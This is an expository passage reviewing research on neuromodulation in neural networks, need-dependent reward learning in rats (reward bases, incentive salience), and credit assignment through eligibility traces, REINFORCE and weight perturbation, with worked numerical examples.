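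Tsuda and colleagues compared their networks' behavior at intermediate doses with that of real fruit flies. Starved flies extend their feeding tube for weaker sugar solutions than fed flies do, and dopamine controls this sensitivity. The researchers trained networks to match fed flies at a factor of 1 and flies starved for two days at a factor of 5. At a factor of 3, which the networks had never encountered, their average response was close to that of flies starved for one day. Any smooth transition would have produced an intermediate response, so this result supports the model only modestly. Individual networks also varied a great deal. In a set of 30 at a factor of 3, the sugar concentration needed for a 50 percent chance of a response ranged from 48 to 194 millimolar.

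### Training a line of weights

Multiplying all the weights by m moves the network along a straight line in *weight space*, the space in which each possible set of weights is one point. That line always points directly away from zero, so its direction cannot be chosen separately from the weights themselves. Benjamin and colleagues remove this restriction and train both ends of the line:

W(s) = (1 − s)P₁ + sP₂.

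P₁ and P₂ are complete sets of weights for the same network, and the signal s runs from 0 to 1. At s = 0.25, each weight is three-quarters of its value in P₁ plus a quarter of its value in P₂.

They also changed the learning procedure so that adjusting the network for one value of s disturbs the rest of the line as little as possible. If the network makes an error at s = 0, ordinary training moves only P₁. Their rule also moves P₂ half as far in the opposite direction, so the line pivots around a point two-thirds of the way from P₁ to P₂.

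A line suits a condition with two ends. For a condition that returns to its starting point, such as the angle of a rotated picture, they used an ellipse:

W(s) = P₁ + P₂ cos(2πs) + P₃ sin(2πs).

They tested this with small photographs in ten categories, each rotated by some angle, and set s to match the angle. They trained the network on only a fixed subset of the angles, in some runs about a tenth of them, and tested it on all of them. The ellipse network recognized pictures at new angles better than an ordinary network did, even when the ordinary network also received the angle as an input. It also stayed accurate with sparser training angles than the ordinary network did.

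Some of the ellipse's advantage may come from two differences in setup rather than from the shape of the curve. The ordinary networks received the angle only after their image-processing layers, so those layers could not adjust to it, whereas the ellipse changed the weights there too. An ellipse also stores three full sets of weights instead of one. Still, it is surprising that such a rigid curve through weight space works at all.

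In another test, s was the amount of random noise in each picture. A line of weights did only slightly better than the ordinary networks. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the amount of noise was a poor guide to what the network needed, because noise creates uncertainty only for pictures close to the border between two categories. An ellipse did not improve accuracy on ordinary upright pictures when the position along it was chosen at random and so carried no information. The method helps when the signal follows a regular structure in the task and the curve has a matching shape.

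### Adding and multiplying together

Neuromodulators change both how easily neurons fire and how strong their synapses are, and the two effects may be useful in different ways. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (Vedovati and Ching, 2024) compared them in recurrent networks that had to remember a position on a circle and then respond according to one of four contexts. One kind of network received the context as an added input, which the paper calls excitability modulation. In another, the context scaled the weights, and training could set the amount of scaling separately for different connections. A third kind used both kinds of modulation.

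Networks with only the added input needed up to six times as many neurons to learn the same number of tasks. Networks with both mechanisms learned slightly more tasks than those with weight scaling alone, but their main advantage appeared when the context signal was ambiguous. As the researchers added noise to the signal, the combined networks' responses stayed much steadier than those of the other two types.

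The equations suggest why added inputs and weight scaling affect activity differently. In these networks, a neuron with zero summed input has zero output, so if all activity is at zero, scaling the weights leaves it there, but an added input can move it away. Scaling can rotate or reshape the patterns of activity around that point. In plots, the activity that stored positions on the circle formed a ring for each context. Added inputs shifted the rings sideways, weight scaling rotated them, and networks that combined the two methods did both.

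Vedovati and Ching then gave the trained networks a fifth context and retrained only the numbers that linked this context to the network. Networks that used only the added input learned quickly but reached limited performance, and those that used only weight scaling learned more slowly. Networks that used both learned faster than an ordinary network that was free to change all its weights. Because the retraining changed nothing that the four old tasks relied on, the networks necessarily kept their performance on those tasks in every case.

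### Why a few directions can carry behavior

A network of 100 neurons has 10,000 possible connections, so it may seem odd that moving them all along one line has any orderly effect. Research on *low-rank* networks offers an explanation. In the simplest case, of rank one, the weight from neuron j to neuron i is ℓᵢrⱼ, the product of one number for the receiving neuron and one for the sending neuron. If fⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, the recurrent input to neuron i is

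ℓᵢ × (r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + … + r₁₀₀f₁₀₀).

The sum in brackets is the same for every neuron, so the network in effect computes one number from its own activity and broadcasts it back to all its neurons. Each neuron then multiplies that number by its own ℓᵢ. All 10,000 weights follow from 200 numbers, and the feedback can push the activity along only one direction. A rank-three network adds three such components, so its feedback can push the activity along three directions. A signal that changes the strength of one component therefore changes the activity of the whole population in a coordinated way.

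Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, built a network to exploit this. A small controlling network, with as few as 5 neurons, produces a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each component of a larger network with about 100 neurons:

W(t) = s₁(t)ℓ₁r₁ᵀ + s₂(t)ℓ₂r₂ᵀ + s₃(t)ℓ₃r₃ᵀ.

Each term ℓrᵀ is a rank-one component, and the multipliers can change from moment to moment. In a simplified version without the curve f, activity along component k fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − sₖ). Raising the multiplier sₖ from 0 to 0.9 makes the activity last ten times as long, so one number can determine whether the network loses information quickly or retains it.

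The team trained these networks to measure the interval between two cues and later produce a ramp of the same length. After learning four intervals, the networks handled longer and shorter ones more accurately than low-rank networks with about as many trainable parameters but no controller. When the researchers froze one of the three multipliers near its starting value, the network could no longer adjust the ramp's slope.

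In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to report a remembered direction, a visible direction, or the opposite of a visible direction. They then froze the larger network and trained only the controller on a fourth task, reporting the opposite of a remembered direction. The controller usually succeeded, and did so more reliably than a low-rank network with retrained input weights, even though that network had more parameters to adjust. The larger network had learned the parts of the fourth task but never the whole task. A few multipliers that vary over time can therefore combine stored parts in new ways, rather than only select from a fixed list.

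These were small networks, and Costacurta and colleagues did not compare them with brain recordings. They also built the low rank into the design, and a network trained without this constraint may not be low-rank. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) examined networks free to use all their connections. In the main task, a simulated agent moved along a track at varying speeds and had to stop in a reward zone. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the agent had to track its position from its speed.

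In a large network with unrestricted weights, two directions of activity were enough to represent the agent's position, and the values along them controlled its main decision, whether to stop. The agent never stopped when the researchers held these two values at their levels for a place far from the reward, and it stopped all along the track when they held them at their levels for the reward zone.

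Those two numbers were not enough to perform the task well. Hawes and Nolan split the weights into rank-one components, ordered from strongest to weakest, and rebuilt the network from the strongest ones. Five components earned more than 75 percent of the reward at the usual speeds, but earning more than 99 percent required at least 224. At half the usual speed, a network with 128 components earned no reward on trials without a cue. The weaker components corrected errors. After a sudden change of speed, the full network estimated its position wrongly for one step and then recovered, while a network with only two components stayed wrong. Hawes and Nolan also found this pattern in a two-dimensional maze.

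A coarse signal can therefore change the main decision by moving activity along a few directions, while the accuracy of the behavior depends on many weak connections that the signal does not adjust individually. A simple picture of the activity can also leave out directions that the behavior depends on. One direction in these networks accounted for only 4.1 percent of the variation in activity, yet holding it at zero cut performance on uncued trials by 93 percent.

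### Signals the network has not learned

Tsuda's networks could use a ninefold increase in every weight because they had trained with it. Hawes and Nolan increased every recurrent weight in a trained network by only 10 percent, without training it for the change, and reward fell to 12.8 percent. The activity moved far outside its usual range. The two tasks are different, and tracking a position is probably more delicate than choosing between "go" and "no-go". This may be because, under the formula for fading activity, a component with a strength of 0.95 loses its activity slowly, but a 10 percent increase raises its strength to 1.045 and makes the activity grow.

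Training with the signal present lets the rest of the network adapt to it. *Learned adaptive properties for mitigation of weight perturbations in embedded spiking networks* reports that one global number restored the accuracy of recurrent networks after their weights were disturbed. Every neuron received the same number, but training had given each its own response to it, through its firing threshold or its time constant. The method did not work in networks without feedback connections.

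A new value of a familiar signal is an easier test than a new signal. Values between the trained ones usually produced intermediate behavior in Tsuda's networks, though the doses required differed widely between networks, and the ellipse of weights worked at angles between those used in its training. Going beyond the trained range was riskier. Tsuda's networks had all passed the same test at the trained settings, but when Tsuda and colleagues raised the factor above its training value, some networks behaved as before, while in others the activity left its usual paths and the answers became wrong.

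A signal that played no part in training can still change a network's behavior predictably. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* describes an experiment in which Wainstein and colleagues trained a network to classify an image as it gradually changed from a plane into a shark. They changed the gain of the network's neurons only after training. Higher gain made the network switch its answer from plane to shark earlier, and lower gain made it switch later. The network had already learned both answers, and the gain affected only the timing of the switch. Their analysis suggests that higher gain made it easier for the network's activity to move from one stable pattern to another.

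## How can a bodily need change learned preferences at once?

In one experiment, rats responded sensibly to a bodily need they had never felt before. They approached something they had learned to avoid, the first time they encountered it in that state. This experiment is the basis for Beren Millidge's claim that the brain can redirect learned behavior without retraining, although his post misnames one author, Robinson, as Morrison.

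### A lever that turned attractive

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes staying pressed against the far wall.

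The researchers then injected two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so this state was new to the rats. The next day, the salt lever came out, but no salt water followed. The rats went to it on its first appearance, sniffed it, nibbled it and pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not simply made them more interested in levers in general.

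Later that day the rats tasted the salt water again and mostly showed signs of enjoying it, but this did not make the lever more attractive. Several days later, with their salt balance restored, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the salt water in the meantime. The preference had changed in both directions without new experience of the salt, which points to selecting rather than teaching.

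The appeal of a place can change in the same way. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. Later, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment, while normal rats preferred the water compartment. Swapping their states swapped their preferences. Salt may be an extreme case, however. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only known food that can either reward or punish an animal depending on the state of its body.

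### Why one stored value is not enough

A learner that stores only a single value for each situation has to relearn that value when the reward changes. For the salt lever, the stored value would be negative, with no record of why. Such a learner would have kept avoiding the lever at least until it tasted the salt water in the new bodily state, but the rats approached the lever before they had done so.

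Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Leaving out later rewards, it amounts to

attraction = r + log κ,

where r is the learned value and κ stands for the state of the body and brain. In the ordinary state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −1, raising κ to about 7.4 adds 2 and makes the attraction 1. Multiplying r by a positive gain could not do this, because the result would stay negative.

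κ must shift the value of only those cues that the rat connects with salt. If it acted on every cue alike, the third lever, with a learned value near 0, would have become attractive too. Robinson and Berridge therefore argue that the rats used a memory of the salty taste itself, separate from any memory of how good or bad it was.

### One value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain keeps different kinds of reward apart while it learns and combines them only when it evaluates its options. Let rᵢ(x) be the amount of reward of kind i, such as food, water or salt, in situation x. The body's current need for that kind sets a number mᵢ, the *drive*. The total reward is

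r(x) = m₁r₁(x) + m₂r₂(x) + …

The brain learns a separate value function for each kind:

Vᵢ(x) = the average of (rᵢ now + γrᵢ one step later + γ²rᵢ two steps later + …).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Each value function has its own reward prediction error,

δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x),

where x′ is the next situation, and each step of learning moves Vᵢ(x) by a small fraction of δᵢ. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the total value for a fixed set of drives is

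V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

When the body's needs change, the brain only has to change the drives in this sum.

Suppose an animal has learned that one option is worth 0.9 in food and 0.1 in water, and another is worth 0.2 in food and 0.8 in water. When the animal is hungry, with a food drive of 1 and a water drive of 0.2, the first option is worth 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 and the second 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36. If the two drives swap, the first is worth 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.28 and the second 0.04 + 0.8 = 0.84. The choice flips although the four stored numbers haven't changed. The options tie when the drives are equal, and their values change smoothly as the drives change.

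In the salt experiment, the stored value would be the amount of salt to expect after the lever appears. Millidge and colleagues simulated this with a salt drive of −1 in training and 0.5 after the injections, which reversed the simulated preference at once. They chose 0.5 to match the rats' behavior, so the simulation shows that the model can produce the reversal but does not predict its size. They suggest that the drive could follow the gap between the body's ideal and current salt levels, so that it has the right sign the first time the rat needs salt. Innate circuits could measure that gap, and the rat would have to learn only how much salt follows the lever.

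The brain must have been tracking salt separately before the shortage began. If it had stored salt together with other unpleasant tastes, no setting of the drives could have picked out the salt lever. Millidge and colleagues assume that evolution supplies the most important categories to track, perhaps including salt, water, protein and social contact, and that animals may learn others.

Animals also tend to learn less about rewards they don't currently need. Millidge and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the model, in which the speed of learning depends on the square of the drive. A rat in this version learns nothing when the drive is exactly zero, but it learns as fast at a drive of −1 as at a drive of 1, so it can learn about salt while disliking it.

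### Where the sum stops working

The sum is correct only for the policy the animal was following when it learned the separate values, because each value depends on what the animal would do next. Suppose a hungry rat comes to a fork. The left path leads to a chamber with two doors, one to food worth 1 and the other to water worth 1. The right path leads to a puddle of water worth 0.3. The rat usually turns left and takes the food door, so it has learned that left is worth 1 in food and 0 in water, while right is worth 0 in food and 0.3 in water.

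If the rat becomes thirsty and no longer wants food, the sum is higher for the puddle. Going to the puddle is better than following the old habit, which would have brought no water, but the best choice would have been to turn left and take the water door. The rat misses this option because its stored value for turning left is based on then taking the food door.

This is an example of the *policy improvement theorem*. If an agent knows the values of its current policy exactly and always picks the action with the highest value, the new policy is at least as good as the old one, but not necessarily optimal. Millidge and colleagues write that their model adapts instantly to the "optimal value function" for new needs, which is too strong for tasks with several decisions. The distinction doesn't matter in the salt task, because nothing the rat did affected what came next. In their simulation of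 an agent searching a room of 36 squares for whichever of three objects was currently valuable, the agent still needed some retraining after each change. They attribute this to imprecise learned values, but the values' dependence on the old policy could also contribute.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) offers a partial remedy. *Successor features* are predictions of how much of each reward-relevant feature an agent will encounter under a given policy. If the features are amounts of food and water, these predictions are the same as the separate value functions in reward bases. The paper proves that an agent that stores these predictions for several policies, and always chooses the action with the highest value under any of them, will do at least as well as every stored policy, provided the values are exact. If the rat had also stored a policy from an earlier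 period of thirst, turning left would be worth 1 in water under that policy, so the rat would turn left.

An older method, the *successor representation*, stores how often each situation will follow every other one. It can calculate values for any new reward, including kinds the agent has never tracked separately. For the room of 36 squares it needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers. Reward bases with three kinds of reward need only 108, but they can't handle arbitrary new goals.

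Millidge later concluded that he had partly rederived work by Emo Todorov and collaborators from 2007 to 2012. They studied *linearly solvable* control problems, in which an agent is penalized for changing what would happen without its control. Optimal solutions to these problems can be combined, so the dependence on one old policy disappears. Strictly speaking, the exponentials of the reward functions add, although *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* describes this as adding the reward functions themselves. If v is the best achievable value, eᵛ obeys a linear equation, so for tasks that differ only in their final rewards, mixing the exponentials of those rewards mixes eᵛ in the same proportions. If eᵛ is 2 for one task and 4 for another, an equal mix gives 3 and a value of about 1.10, whereas averaging the two values would give 1.04. Most control problems do not have this form. Millidge cites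 signs that similar combinations work approximately in deep networks, but he calls the evidence at large scale speculative.

A commenter on his post objected that actions cannot be averaged, but reward bases blend the values of actions instead. Blending the movements themselves would be a serious problem, because a driver at an intersection who may want to turn left or right would end up going straight ahead. Suppose left is worth 1 in food, right is worth 1 in water and straight ahead is worth nothing. If the drives for food and water are both 0.5, left and right each have a value of 0.5 and straight ahead has a value of 0, so going straight is still the worst option.

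The animal must still break the tie and then stick to its choice. The same commenter suggested that a recurrent network could do this by settling into one stable pattern of activity, which would keep the turn going until it was complete. Another commenter replied that the basal ganglia are thought to let one movement plan through while suppressing its close competitors.

### What dopamine recordings can settle

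If the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, some dopamine neurons should respond more to cues for one kind than for another. Millidge and colleagues could find only one published set of recordings that could test this, from 19 neurons in one monkey. The monkey saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response to a reward's value depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. None of 1,000 shuffles of the reward labels produced as many such neurons. One neuron that tracked the amount of juice fired less than usual after the picture for the larger portion of banana, the monkey's second-favorite reward.

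Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards. This does not fit the simplest version of the model, in which each kind of reward has its own neurons, but the researchers showed in a simulation that a network with mixed signals can still learn the correct values. The recordings do not test whether need changes how the brain combines those values, because the monkey wanted both rewards throughout. They also came from only one animal, so the result needs repeating.

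Experiments that change an animal's needs are more relevant. In one experiment that Millidge and colleagues modeled, rats ate their fill of one of two rewards. On the first trial afterwards, before the rats had received that reward again, its cue triggered less dopamine release. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) also reports a rapid drop after satiety, with no new pairing of cue and reward. A single stored value cannot explain this, but planning could. Robke and colleagues conclude that both planning-like and model-free mechanisms contribute.

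### Rats that needed a taste first

Other rats failed a test that looks much like the salt experiment. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Steven Byrnes, 2024) describes how Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain only if they had earlier drunk the sugar water while thirsty, in sessions without a lever.

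Reward bases has trouble explaining this result, because thirst should have raised the lever's value at once. Perhaps the rats learned little about the lever's water because they were not thirsty during training, as the second version of the model predicts. But then the earlier drinking should not have helped much, because there was no lever in those sessions.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies motivation in the brain, explains the two results with many small learned predictors. Each one predicts a particular bodily event, such as the taste of salt, and sends its prediction to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Innate circuits there combine the prediction with the state of the body. If the animal is short of salt and a salty taste seems imminent, these circuits make whatever the animal is thinking of doing more appealing. The prediction is the same whether or not the animal needs salt,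 and only the innate response to it changes. Byrnes has called this "at least vaguely akin" to reward bases.

He adds that these predictors cover only the near future, while a separate, larger predictor of general value covers a longer period. In the salt experiment, the squirt came after 8 seconds, as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Balleine found in 1992 that a change in hunger immediately affected how often rats opened the flap, but not how often they pressed the lever. For example, rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but didn't go to collect the food.

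Reward bases could accommodate this with a low discount factor for each kind of reward. If γ is 0.5 per step, a reward four steps away counts for about 6 percent of its full value, so a change in drive would barely affect the lever's value. The brain would then need something else to motivate the long sequence of actions, such as Byrnes's general predictor. In 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, because some bodily predictions in people seem to reach further ahead.

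### Learning the need or imagining the taste

The general predictor could take the body's state as another input. A reader of Millidge's post suggested the same for the policy itself, and Millidge objected that this works only for needs the animal has already felt. But the rats' need may not have been entirely new. Byrnes points out that they were probably slightly short of salt at times and that some of their food must have tasted a little salty. They could have learned the general rule from these mild cases, though Byrnes prefers another explanation.

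Such earlier learning can easily go unnoticed. When other researchers repeated the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water, the rats preferred the lever even though they had never drunk the sugar water while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that the weak solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) argues instead that the salt-deprived rats used a model of what the lever predicts. The lever would bring the salty taste to mind, and the rats would judge that taste by their present state. Consistent with this, most of the rats in the salt experiment licked their lips or paws when the lever appeared, as they do for a pleasant taste. In other experiments, animals came to dislike a food after its cue was paired with illness, even though the food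 was absent. This suggests that a cue can call up a particular food as well as a value.

The difficulty is that the rats had no memory of pleasant saltiness to put into the model, so something else had to supply a new value for the remembered taste. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), an earlier post he has since replaced, Byrnes doubted that the brain could run its whole reward system on imagined events. He thought it more plausible that the reward depends partly on what the animal is thinking about. On that view, imagination and innate evaluation work together, and the disagreement is over how much of the future the animal must represent.

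An experiment that Dickinson and Nicholas published in 1983 suggests that salt-deprived rats do not always plan. In Byrnes's simplified description, one door in the cage led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door while the water door opened by itself, and for others it was the reverse. The researchers then made the rats short of salt and tested them with the doors shut and the lever disconnected. Both groups pressed equally often, though a rat planning to get salt should have pressed more if the lever had opened the salt door. The rats did press more when they were short of salt, apparently because the cage itself reminded them of salt.

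This is also evidence against a version of reward bases that stores a separate salt value for each action. Neither result rules out planning in other situations. Millidge and colleagues argue that simpler learning could also produce the change, but they do not deny that mammals plan.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

A longer gap between the lever and the salt water would test Byrnes's proposal. If it is right, rats in the normal state might still learn to avoid the lever, because the general predictor predicts further ahead, but a salt shortage should no longer make them approach it. In reward bases with a single salt value, avoidance and approach depend on the same stored number, so they should weaken together. Rats that plan should still approach the lever as long as they have learned that salt water follows it.

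Another test would be to teach the sequence in pieces. Rats could first learn that a tone comes before a light, and later that the light comes before salt water. If a salt shortage then made them respond to the tone, they must have combined the two lessons. Reward bases would give the tone no salt value, because the light did not yet predict salt when the rats heard the tone. Byrnes's account allows either result, since the tone might bring the light to mind and activate the salt predictor.

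Researchers could test whether earlier experience matters by raising one group of rats with occasional mild salt shortages and keeping another group's salt level as steady as possible. If only the first group approached the lever during its first severe shortage, that would suggest rats learn to use salt need as they learn to use any other input. If both groups approached it equally, an innate link between salt shortage and the expected taste would be more likely.

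Recordings could follow the same dopamine neurons as animals go from hungry to thirsty. If the brain uses reward bases with need-scaled errors, neurons tuned to water cues should respond more strongly in thirst, and neurons tuned to food cues less. Because planning could also influence those neurons, a stronger experiment would temporarily silence the cortical areas that help evaluate outcomes and test whether rats still approach the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge found signs of increased activity in several reward-related regions when the salt lever appeared during a salt shortage. The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is often linked to judging outcomes, was not statistically significant, and their method could not show whether the change in behavior depended on activity there.

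## How can a single reward number train many connections?

Every connection receives the same reward number, but learning requires each one to change in its own way. The problem of working out which connections were responsible for a good or bad result is called *credit assignment*. In a common solution, each connection keeps a record of its own recent activity, and the shared number determines whether that record makes the connection stronger or weaker.

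### Traces that wait for a reward

A *Hebbian* learning rule changes a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. A *three-factor rule* adds another influence, such as a burst of dopamine, and without it the synapse stays the same. The reward often comes a second or more after the action that earned it, so the synapse needs an *eligibility trace*, a temporary mark that recent activity leaves behind. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule as two equations. In a simple form they are

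de/dt = xy − e/τ

dw/dt = Me.

Here x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, e is the trace, τ sets how slowly the trace fades, w is the weight and M is the shared signal. If one synapse has a trace of 0.5 and its neighbor has a trace of 0, a positive burst of M strengthens the first and leaves the second unchanged. A negative M weakens the first.

The trace has to last about as long as the action it supports. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who manages to grasp a bottle on the third try. A trace that fades in a tenth of a second is gone when the milk arrives, while one that lasts ten seconds gives the two failed attempts almost as much credit as the successful one. For simple actions, theorists therefore predicted traces of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds.

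Direct evidence has come only in the past dozen years or so. In one experiment that Gerstner and colleagues review, researchers stimulated individual synapses in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the basal ganglia, and made the receiving neuron fire just afterwards. They activated dopamine fibers at various delays. Much as predicted, the synapses grew if the dopamine came during the stimulation or up to a second after it ended, but not if it came four seconds after.

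Other brain areas have different time windows and use different chemicals. In slices of visual cortex, noradrenaline strengthened synapses when it arrived up to 5 seconds after the right pattern of activity, but not after 10. The opposite firing order left a shorter trace, during which serotonin weakened the synapse. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, may not always follow a three-factor rule. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* models one of its areas with a trace that depends only on the sending neuron, because experiments there contradict rules that require both neurons to be active together.

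### The REINFORCE rule

A trace connects a synapse to a later reward, but the resulting changes do not necessarily improve behavior. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) identified a kind of trace that guarantees improvement on average. He called the resulting family of learning rules REINFORCE.

The units in his networks behave partly at random. Take a unit that fires (y = 1) with probability p and otherwise stays silent (y = 0), where p rises smoothly with the weighted sum of its inputs. Let P(y) be the probability of each output and R(y) the average reward that follows it. The unit's average reward is the sum of P(y)R(y) over the two outputs. Changing one of its weights w changes P(y) but not R(y), so the slope of the average reward is

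sum of R(y) × dP(y)/dw = sum of P(y) × R(y) × d ln P(y)/dw.

The two sides are equal because the derivative of ln P is the derivative of P divided by P. The right-hand side is an average over trials of the reward times d ln P/dw. The network therefore doesn't have to calculate the sum, because every trial supplies a random sample of it. For a unit whose p follows the standard logistic curve, d ln P/dw works out to (y − p)x, where x is the input arriving through that weight. The update is

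Δw = α(r − b)(y − p)x.

Here r is the reward on this trial, α sets the step size, and b is a *baseline*, usually a running average of past rewards. The term (y − p)x records how far the unit's output departed from its average and which inputs were active at the time. If the unit fires more than usual and the reward is higher than usual, the weights on its active inputs grow.

Every unit in the network can apply this rule with the same r. Williams proved that the average update then points along the *gradient*, the direction in weight space in which the average reward rises fastest. Computing a unit's update requires no information about how later units use its output.

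The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average, because y − p is zero on average. Suppose a unit fires half the time, its input is 1, and the reward is 11 when it fires and 10 when it doesn't. Leaving out α, the update without a baseline is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 when the unit fires and 10 × (−0.5) = −5 when it doesn't. The average is 0.25, which is in the right direction, but single updates are about twenty times as large and often have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when the unit fires and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 when it doesn't, so every trial moves the weight in the right direction by the same amount.

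Without a baseline, the swings can also move the unit until it always outputs the worse option. It can then get stuck there because it no longer produces the other output. Williams showed that this can happen even though the average movement is always toward the better option.

A baseline matters even more for the simple Hebbian trace in the equations above, which contains xy instead of x(y − p). That trace is not zero on average, so it pushes the weights in a direction unrelated to reward unless M averages to zero. This is one reason theorists usually define M as reward minus expected reward. Dopamine may carry a signal of this kind.

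For a task with many steps and one reward at the end, each weight adds up its record over all the steps and multiplies the total by the reward. This takes only one stored number per weight, but it gives every step the same credit, so if one decision out of a hundred mattered, the other 99 add noise. Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it worked, and that this version was especially slow. If the record fades over time, recent choices get more credit. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* describes this as a rule of thumb for tasks where rewards soon follow the actions that produce them.

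### The cost of trying 10,000 directions at once

The slowness has a geometric cause. A method called *weight perturbation* randomly nudges all N weights in a network and measures how much the reward changes. If g is the true gradient and z is the random nudge, a small nudge changes the reward by g·z, the sum of each weight's slope times its nudge. The method then estimates the gradient as (g·z)z, so it moves the weights in the direction of the nudge if the reward rose and in the opposite direction if it fell, in proportion to the change.

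With nudges from a bell curve with a variance of 1, the average estimate is exactly g. But each estimate also contains a great deal of movement in irrelevant directions. After averaging K trials, the squared length of the estimate is about (K + N + 1)/K times that of g. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

K/(K + N + 1).

This is the share of the step's squared length that lies along the gradient, and the rest is noise. With 10,000 weights and one trial, the share is 1/10,002, or 0.01 percent, and the step is 89.4 degrees away from the gradient. After 10,000 trials, the share is 10,000/20,001, or 50 percent, and the angle is 45 degrees. Reaching 90 percent takes about 90,000 trials. These figures assume that the network measures the reward perfectly and that the nudges are the only source of randomness.

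In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* (2005), Werfel, Xie and Seung derived the same scaling in a different way. They calculated how fast a single-layer network learns with the exact gradient, weight perturbation, or *node perturbation*, which adds noise to the units' outputs instead of their weights. When each method uses its best step size, node perturbation is slower than the exact gradient by a factor equal to the number of outputs. Weight perturbation is slower than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs. They checked the theory on a simulated network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, where node perturbation is about 25 times slower than the exact gradient and weight perturbation about 500 times slower. The network has 20 × 25 = 500 weights, so weight perturbation's slowdown is proportional to the number of weights, which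 matches the formula's scaling with N.

For one trial, the formula makes the estimate's squared length N + 2 times too large, where N is the number of weights. The largest safe step in Werfel and colleagues' equations shrinks by the same factor. The steps have to be small because the sideways movement would otherwise do more harm than the forward movement does good.

If all three methods take equally tiny steps, they learn at the same rate. Over many steps, the sideways movements largely cancel out and the small movements along the gradient add up. A network that learns from one number can therefore follow nearly the same path as one that receives the full gradient, but the network with the full gradient could have taken steps hundreds of times larger.

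### What saves trials and what allows bigger steps

Werfel and colleagues analyzed a case close to the worst, in which every direction in weight space matters equally. In practice, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) used weight perturbation to adapt very large language models to new tasks. Their method, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, nudges all the weights and compares the resulting scores. It performed comparably to ordinary training on several tasks and needed as little as a twelfth of the memory, although classical theory implied that it would be hopelessly slow for models this large.

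Malladi and colleagues credit the models' earlier training and the use of suitable prompts. This preparation could help by leaving only a few directions that matter for the new task. The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and its curvature in a given direction is how quickly its slope changes in that direction. The *effective rank* of the loss surface, which measures roughly how many directions matter, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one.

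Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, but its loss curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in the other 9,900. The effective rank is 100. The estimate from one trial is still 89.4 degrees from the gradient, because the nudges go in all 10,000 directions. But most of the sideways movement is in flat directions, where it doesn't affect the loss. The limit on the step size depends on 102 instead of 10,002, so the steps can be 98 times larger and training needs far fewer of them. A low effective rank speeds up learning without making any single estimate more accurate. However, the flat directions are only flat for this task, and drifting along them might damage something else the network has learned.

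*Structured exploration* can reduce the number of trials needed for an accurate estimate. If a designer knows which 100 directions matter and nudges the weights only along those, N in the formula drops to 100, and 100 trials give an angle of 45 degrees. The directions must be chosen well, because a random set of 100 out of 10,000 contains on average only 1 percent of the gradient's squared length. After 100 trials with a random set, the estimate would have about 0.5 percent of its squared length along the full gradient, compared with 1 percent for nudging everything.

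In any network, a layer's weights can affect the result only through the layer's outputs. Node perturbation uses this by adding noise to the outputs, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs has 10,000 weights but only 10 dimensions to explore. Each weight's share of the change can be computed locally because its input is available there. REINFORCE has the same advantage, since its randomness is also in the units' outputs.

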